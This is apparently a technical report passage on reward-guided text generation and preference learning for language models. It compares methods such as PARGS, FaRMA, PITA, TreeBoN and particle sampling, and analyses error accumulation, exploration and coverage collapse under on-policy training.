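ARGS improved on unguided generation in all three tasks, so its prefix scores carried useful information. PARGS did better than ARGS, but best-of-10 did much better than PARGS with both of the larger models. When GPT-4 judged responses to the general instructions, PARGS won 29% of its comparisons with best-of-10 and tied 19%.

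Best-of-10 also used much more compute than guidance. Rashid and colleagues estimate that guidance added 0.47 times the compute of ordinary generation with Llama 2, which was about 20 times larger than its reward model, while best-of-10 added 9 times. With GPT-2 Large, which is closer in size to its reward model, guidance added 4.3 times. Guidance with Llama 2 therefore gave a small improvement for little extra compute, and an equal-compute comparison would have used best-of-1 or best-of-2.

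PARGS has the same weakness as averages. If we train it on random pairs from the toy model, it scores A about 0.30 above B, and their averages also differ by 0.30. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods can undervalue a prefix of the best answer. In its example for averages, one prefix leads equally often to the best answer, worth 6, and to an answer worth −6, so its average is 0. Guidance therefore prefers another prefix that always leads to an answer worth 4.

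The new method, FaRMA, gives each prefix the utility of its best completion. Training alternates between the usual loss on complete outputs and a penalty on the squared difference between a prefix's score and the score of its best one-token extension. In the toy model, A would score 1 and B would score 2, so greedy guidance would find BB. The network also scores every next token in one pass, whereas earlier methods ran the reward model separately for each candidate.

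On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, FaRMA scored 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 0.98 without guidance. FaRMA took 5 minutes to generate 100 summaries, while PARGS took 31. On dialogue, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS scored 1.63, a difference within the margin of error. The paper did not test best-of-N.

Rashid and colleagues argue that prefix values shouldn't depend on the frozen model. This makes sense if we want the single best output, but the tilted distribution does depend on the frozen model. If we sample at β = 1 with the highest utilities as prefix values, the worthless output BA has a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.18 under the frozen model and 0.10 under the exact rule. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary at each step also favours any token whose value the network overestimates.

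### Estimating values from the frozen model's own completions

We can also estimate a soft prefix value by averaging exp(û/β) over repeated completions, like those that can turn outcome labels into step labels. This is far too slow during generation, because a 500-token answer with ten candidates per token and ten completions per candidate would require generating about 12.5 million tokens. Ten completions may also be too few. After a B in the toy model, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten produces BB, and the prefix then appears worthless.

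The usual alternative is to train a network in advance. We draw complete outputs from the frozen model, score each one, and use every prefix as a training example with the final result as its target. The network minimises

E[(W(s) − exp(û(x,y)/β))²],

where y is the complete output that began with s. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional average, so with enough data β · log W(s) is the soft prefix value for û. Using û itself as the target gives the average value instead.

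This needs only one score per output, however many prefixes it contains. But a small β makes the targets very uneven. At β = 0.25, the toy model's targets are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the 2% of outputs that are BB account for 73% of the overall average. A training set with few examples of BB will therefore give inaccurate values. The values also apply only to the frozen model that generated the completions, so a different model needs a new network.

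*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) lists other ways to learn these values. One is to train a classifier to tell whether a prefix comes from an output of the tilted distribution or from an ordinary output. The log-odds of a perfect classifier would equal V(s)/β up to a constant. Another is to train the network so that exp(V(s)/β) equals its average over the next token, as it does for exact soft values.

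### Learning a guide directly from comparisons

All these methods for estimating values start from a reward model. PITA doesn't need one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a completion y beats some fixed reference completion y₀ are u(x,y) − u(x,y₀). Writing ℓ(y) for these log-odds, Bobbili and colleagues show that

V(s′) = u(x,y₀) + β · log E[exp(ℓ(y)/β) | s′].

The utility of the reference is the same for every candidate token and cancels, so the chances of beating y₀ are enough to guide generation. The training loop works as follows:

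1. Choose a position at random and write the output up to that point with the current guided model.
2. From there, have the frozen model write one reference completion by always taking its most likely token, and several more by ordinary sampling.
3. Ask a judge whether each sampled completion beats the reference.
4. Train a small network to predict the chance of winning, use it to guide the model, and repeat.

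The formula averages exp(ℓ/β) over completions, but PITA's network learns the average chance of winning, which PITA then converts into log-odds. PITA therefore has the same problem as guidance by average utility. If AA is the reference in the toy model, the average chance of winning is 38% after A and 32% after B, so the log-odds are 0.31 higher after A. At β = 0.25, both methods would produce BB about 7% of the time.

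Bobbili and colleagues prove that if the utility is a weighted sum of known features and the data cover the policies considered, the average shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Their bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, like the bounds for linear utilities in the section on sample complexity. But the proof applies to a utility fitted to complete outputs, so it doesn't cover the substitution of average win rates.

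They tested PITA on GSM8K, with Llama 3 8B as the frozen model and another language model supplying the preferences.

| Method | One answer | Majority of eight | KL from frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 69.1% | 85.8% | 0 |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |
| Q#, trained on true correctness | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q#, with a reward model learned from preferences | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |

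Without the correct labels, PITA nearly matched Q#, another method that learns soft values, while the version that first fitted a reward model did worse than no guidance. Bobbili and colleagues attribute this to unstable reward training, which they found was sensitive to the amount of data. But anyone who can generate eight answers gains little from PITA, since a majority vote among the frozen model's own answers was already 85.8% accurate.

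Guidance helped much more on a puzzle in which the model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. The frozen model had learned to pick the first step at random and then follow that branch correctly. With three branches it succeeded 33% of the time, and PITA raised this to 99.9%. Guidance by average values reached 99.5%, because only the first step needed correcting. DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method, which both change the weights, did no better than the frozen model.

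### Searching over several unfinished outputs

Token-by-token guidance follows a single path, so it can't undo an early mistake. TreeBoN instead keeps many unfinished answers. In its standard setting, the frozen model starts 128 answers and writes the first quarter of each. TreeBoN keeps the 32 best beginnings and continues each in four ways, which again gives 128. It repeats this until the answers are complete, then chooses the one that an ordinary reward model scores highest. The frozen model writes as many tokens as it would for best-of-128.

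In TreeBoN, Qiu and colleagues rank the beginnings of answers using a DPO model's token rewards, each weighted in inverse proportion to the token's position. With GPT-4 as the judge, TreeBoN's answers won about 60% to 65% of comparisons against best-of-128 on four datasets, with 100 prompts from each. On GSM8K, TreeBoN's solve rate was 9 percentage points higher when answers could be up to 576 tokens long.

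When TreeBoN started only eight answers, it used 6.3% of the computation of best-of-128 and still won 55% of comparisons with it. With so few prompts, the two methods could be equally good. Best-of-128 may also have suffered from overoptimisation. TreeBoN needs a DPO model as large as the frozen one, and a developer could use that DPO model to write the answers instead.

Discarding the lowest-ranked beginnings can also remove an output that starts badly and ends well, like BB. Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, instead choose at random which beginnings to keep. The frozen model extends N unfinished outputs by a token or a block of text. The method then samples N of them with replacement, with probability proportional to exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β), the same factor as in the exact rule. This copies promising beginnings and tends to remove weak ones.

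Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, compared this particle method with best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH. They gave each method 32 outputs and ran it 100 times on every problem. A small Qwen model wrote the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored them. The particle method was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems. They saw the same pattern on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

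### How errors accumulate

Token-by-token guidance uses a new estimate at every step, whereas best-of-N uses only one score per output. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each letter is a, b or c with equal probability, and an output is acceptable if it contains no c. Suppose the estimate of exp(V/β) is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a, and otherwise exact. The guided model then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the guided distribution and the one that exact estimates would produce is about 0.19 for outputs of 100 letters and 0.55 for 1,000. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. Every output is still acceptable, so the error changes the mix of outputs without lowering their utility.

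In their other example, small errors in the estimated values do lower the average utility. Without guidance, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Utility is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H for an output of H tokens. Under the exact rule, each token is 1 about 73% of the time. Now suppose each prefix is given the value of the prefix one token shorter. All candidate tokens then have the same value, so guidance does nothing. With 1,000 tokens, no prefix value is wrong by more than about 0.0006, but the average utility is 0.50 instead of 0.73. Guidance depends on differences between the values of nearly identical prefixes, and in a long output these differences can be as small as the errors.

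Zhu and Lu bound the total effect in terms of ε, the largest relative gap between the estimated exp(V/β) of any prefix and its average over the next token. After T tokens, the total variation distance from the target is at most 2Tε. For this bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 500 tokens, ε has to be at most 0.0001.

They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that samples next tokens and looks up estimated values needs on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) steps to come reasonably close to the target. For 500 tokens, this is about 12 million steps at ε = 0.05 but only about 2 at ε = 0.002. If ε is around 1/T, the number of steps that particle methods need grows only polynomially with length. Treating each sentence as one unit, instead of each token, reduces T, but each unit then has many more possible continuations.

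Errors don't accumulate in this way if the estimates are exact soft values for some utility, even the wrong one. The guided model samples exactly from the tilted distribution for that utility, so only the utility's errors on complete outputs matter. The log-ratios of a DPO model have this property automatically, but the estimates of a network trained by regression usually don't. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why implicit values have seemed to guide generation better.

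For other estimates, they propose VGB, an algorithm that can erase tokens as well as add them. At each step, it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise, it either erases the last token, with odds proportional to the estimated exp(V/β) of the current prefix, or adds a token, with odds proportional to that token's probability under the frozen model times the estimated exp(V/β) of the longer prefix. In the example with late values, a move erases the last token 65% of the time if it was a 0 and 41% if it was a 1, so mistakes tend to get erased.

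VGB converges to the tilted distribution if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth and the score for complete outputs is exact. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Lu's lower bound, because a 5% inconsistency at every step can add up to an enormous error over 500 tokens, and the fixed-factor assumption rules out errors that large. But VGB needs at least on the order of H² steps for an output of H tokens, or a million steps for 1,000 tokens. In a test with a small Qwen model writing test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than token-by-token guidance did, but used more computation.

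Particle methods also need more particles as outputs get longer. Golowich and colleagues prove that the standard version can need on the order of √H particles for outputs of length H, even with perfect values. With imperfect values, any particle method that doesn't look ahead needs more particles as length grows.

These results all measure distance from the tilted distribution, which may be the wrong target when we only want one correct answer. On ten of the MATH problems, Golowich and colleagues made the process reward model's scores more or less extreme. Settings that moved the estimated distribution further from the true one often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores eliminate wrong partial solutions more effectively but also eliminate some correct ones. Losing those matters little if at least one correct solution survives.

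## What changes when the model that produces the samples is updated

The report so far assumes that one frozen model writes every output the judge sees. Developers can instead collect comparisons in rounds. They fit û to the first batch, train the model towards outputs that û scores highly, and use the updated model to write the outputs for the next batch.

In the toy model with β = 1, if the first update reaches the tilted distribution, BB's share of the samples rises from 2% to about 8%. Out of 1,000 random pairs from the updated model, about 150 compare BB with a different output, up from 39. The standard error of the utility difference between BB and AA falls from 0.43 to 0.20, and matching that with samples from the frozen model would take more than four times as many labels. AB and BA become rarer, so the standard error of the difference between AA and AB rises slightly, from 0.11 to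 0.13.

If BB had started at one in a trillion, the same update would raise it to about four in a trillion, and in practice no judge would see it. Further updates could multiply its probability again, but only if û already scored BB highly, and no comparison would have trained û to do so. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that online preference training in general still depends on what the current model generates.

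### Fixed and refreshed comparisons

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses on-policy DPO, the simplest way to refresh the data. In each round the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a judge picks one, and DPO trains the next model on that batch. The log-ratios always use the original frozen model as the reference.

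The theory assumes that the target policy tilts the frozen model by a weighted sum of known features. R limits the size of the weights, and C measures how badly a policy within that limit can cover the target's features. In the worst case, any method that compares only the frozen model's outputs needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to estimate the weights to within ε. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), leaving out other logarithms and the number of features. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, the expression for the frozen model is 100,000 and the one for on-policy DPO is 4,900.

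The first batch needs only to bring the model closer to the target. The updated model has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative, and the error keeps shrinking by a constant factor until the batch size limits it. The separation that Kim and colleagues call exponential applies only to the factor that multiplies C. The total number of comparisons still grows as 1/ε² at high accuracy. The first batch also needs about C comparisons, so a model that rarely writes good answers is as much of an obstacle as before.

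In their experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the answers and a reward model judged them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0%. Three passes over fixed comparisons raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds of refreshed comparisons raised it to 45.4%. On Reddit summaries with a smaller model, training on the first round's data soon stopped helping and then made the model worse, while refreshed data kept improving it. But each new round also brought new labels. The summary experiment gave the refreshed method five times as many labels as the fixed one, so it doesn't show how much refreshing helps when the number of labels is the same. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving in labels doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing either, because they also chose informative pairs.

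### Passive and deliberate exploration

On-policy DPO simply samples from the latest model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this passive exploration, because it relies on the model's own randomness to produce anything new. Theorists usually judge such methods by their regret, which is the total shortfall over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π_β) − J(π_t)].

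Here π_t is the policy in round t, J is average utility minus the KL penalty, and π_β is the tilted distribution, which maximises J. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

Without the penalty, a learner that always chooses its current favourite can fail permanently. BB loses its first comparison with AB 12% of the time, and a learner that then drops BB may never try it again. The penalty prevents this because, if utilities run from 0 to 1, tilting by any û leaves every output with at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the frozen model, so an underrated output keeps appearing.

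*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this fact to prove that passive exploration is enough. In each round, the latest policy writes one output, the frozen model writes the other, and the judge compares them. The learner refits û by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far, then tilts the frozen model by the new û to get the next policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

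exp(1/β) · d · log(N · T/δ).

N is the number of candidate utilities, and d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still be hard to predict from earlier ones. The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, that the true utility is among the candidates, and that the learner can fit û and sample from the tilted distribution exactly. The paper proves the same rate for judges whose choices fit no utility. In that case, the target is a policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

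Logarithmic growth is slow. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T, the best possible rate for ordinary bandits without the penalty, by about 32. However, the bound has the same exp(1/β) factor as the paper's bound for fixed data. A developer who never updates the frozen model has a regret of at most T. At β = 0.1, even with d and the other constants set to 1, the guarantee improves on that only after about 276,000 rounds.

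Deliberate exploration could help in this range. The usual approach is optimism, which adds a bonus to û where û is uncertain. In the toy model, if we raise BB's score by two standard errors after the first 1,000 comparisons and leave the scores of better-measured outputs unchanged, the next policy produces BB 17% of the time instead of 8%. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends this kind of method to penalties other than KL divergence.

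However, a bonus leads to useful exploration only if it favours outputs that earlier policies seldom produced, a condition derived in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025). *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they choose the outputs to compare. Its own method targets uncertainty about the utility differences that matter most for improving the policy. The method's regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, and depends only polynomially on the other parameters. This grows faster than log T but avoids the exponential factor. The proof covers only a single prompt.

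In *Greedy Sampling*'s simulations, the greedy method had slightly higher regret than optimism in later rounds. The simulations used only six possible outputs and β = 1, where the exponential factor is small, so they don't cover the small values of β at which exploration should matter most.

### Coverage collapse

The greedy theory assumes that every update reaches the tilted distribution for û. If û ranks the best output first, such an update can't make that output rarer, because the output's weight is at least the average. Gradient training can make it rarer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, and measures coverage by the average number of draws needed to get a best output. It proves that this number can grow exponentially during training even though average utility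 rises at every step, and calls this coverage collapse.

Their illustration has one prompt and 102 outputs. The best output is worth 1 and has probability 1/16, the second is worth 0.8 and has probability 1/3, and the other hundred are worth nothing. Each gradient step raises an output's raw score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its utility exceeds the current average. The average starts at 0.33, so the first step raises the best output's score by 0.0625 × 0.67 ≈ 0.04 and the second's by 0.333 × 0.47 ≈ 0.16. The table shows ten steps with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty.

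| Steps | Best output | Second output | Worthless outputs | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 33.3% | 60.4% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 6.2% | 36.9% | 57.0% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 71.7% | 24.8% | 0.61 |

Average utility nearly doubles while the best output loses almost half its probability. As the second output gains most of the probability, average utility approaches 0.8. The best output's score then rises by only about 0.2 times its small probability per step. With a weak KL penalty towards the frozen model, Huang and colleagues needed 7,364 steps to reach an average utility of 0.99.

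In the theorem, the second output is worth 1 − 3ε, and the aim is to get within ε of the best utility and stay there. Training must pass through a policy that needs on the order of exp(1/(4√ε)) draws to produce the best output. The exponential is about 12 at ε = 0.01 but 72 billion at ε = 0.0001. Although this delay is enormous, a policy stuck on the second output loses only 3ε in this construction. A penalty for moving away from the frozen model doesn't prevent the collapse, because β has to be below about 2.2ε for the final policy to be accurate enough.

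The remedy is to train with a strong penalty for moving away from the current policy and, after some steps, make the updated policy the new reference. If every stage reaches its target exactly, t stages have the same effect as tilting the frozen model with β/t in place of β. The shortfall in average utility is then at most β · log(C_base)/t, where C_base is the frozen model's average number of draws. In the example, training reached 0.99 in 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and in 520 steps when it was reset every ten. Huang and colleagues also prove that if the error at each stage is small enough, every policy along the way still produces a best output at least half as often as the frozen model did, for most prompts. Their full guarantees for training cover only models that adjust weights on fixed features.

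Kim and colleagues object to resets because each one adds another tilt, which is also why resets raise average utility. In the toy model at β = 1, exact stages raise BB to 8%, 24%, 48% and then 73%, and eventually the policy produces only BB. This maximises average utility but is wrong for someone who wants the tilted distribution at β = 1. In their tests, a method with resets peaked at a win rate of 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, while a version that corrected for the earlier tilts reached 44.1%. These differences are small, but resets also compound any error in û. If BB is actually worthless, the same four stages produce a policy that gives a worthless answer 73% of the time.

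Coverage collapse can't happen when the model is frozen. In the 102-output example, 48 draws from the frozen model include the best output 95% of the time, no matter how long a developer uses it.

### When the environment responds at random

When an agent uses tools, it chooses the commands in its record, but a search engine or a website determines the replies. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that this makes data from a fixed model less informative about the best policy.

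In a simplified version of Liu's example, an agent can either try a tool or give up. Giving up is worth 0. Each try has a 50% chance of success, which is worth 1 and ends the task. After a failed try, the agent faces the same choice again. The frozen agent tries half the time, while the best policy under the KL penalty with β = 1 tries 67% of the time. Ten failed tries in a row happen about once in a million runs of the frozen agent and once in 56,000 runs of the best policy, so they are 19 times as likely under the best policy. For twenty failures the ratio is about 350, and it keeps growing with the number of failures.

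In plain text generation, nothing random follows a token, so the ratio never exceeds the earlier limit of exp(1/β), about 2.7 here. In the tool example, the decision to try has a soft value of 0.71, which drops to 0.42 after a failure. The policy can't influence that drop, and each failure adds 0.29 to the log of the ratio.

The frozen model's coverage still has a limit to how bad it can get. Liu proves that an event with probability p under the best policy has a probability of at least

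exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the frozen model, where H is the effective number of steps and each step's reward is at most 1. With β = 6H, an event that the best policy reaches 1% of the time appears in at least one of every 16,000 runs of the frozen model. A pessimistic method can therefore learn from the frozen model's data alone, with a sample size polynomial in 1/ε, if β is at least 1.4H. That is a strong penalty, under which the best policy at most roughly doubles the probability of any single action.

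Liu also proves that some overhead is unavoidable, but with the constants in the proof it becomes large only when H/ε exceeds about ten million. The results apply to environments with finitely many states and a recorded reward for each step, not to comparisons. They still suggest that refreshing the data is more valuable for agents than for plain text, because an updated agent reaches long, unlucky sequences far more often.

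### The costs of updating

Each round needs new labels, which take time to collect when the judges are human. Old comparisons remain valid evidence about utility whichever model wrote the outputs. *Greedy Sampling* keeps them all, while on-policy DPO trains only on the latest batch. Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs two rounds and avoids the dependence on C by taking half its samples from a design computed in advance. But the design can include outputs that the frozen model almost never writes, and computing it requires a list of the possible outputs for every prompt.

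If developers keep û fixed to avoid collecting new labels, its errors can grow as the model is updated. In the toy model, the earlier coverage bound on the average error rises from 0.12 after one update to 0.52 after four updates with resets.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where refreshing the data failed. With an external reward model choosing among 16 answers, DPO on fixed data rose about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there. DPO on refreshed data stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much less stable. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model learns to exploit features that the reward model scores too highly. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kim and colleagues also used a fixed external reward model and found that refreshing helped.

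Updating the model also removes the fixed baseline. A 60% win rate against the previous model means something different in every round. Prefix values or a choice of N tuned on the old model may not suit the new one. The fitted ranking can also change when the judges' preferences don't, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. If the three outputs start equally common, one update at β = 1 reduces C's share from 33% to 15%, enough to move A ahead of B. The new ranking is right, but a developer who saw only the two sets of scores might conclude that the judges' preferences had changed.
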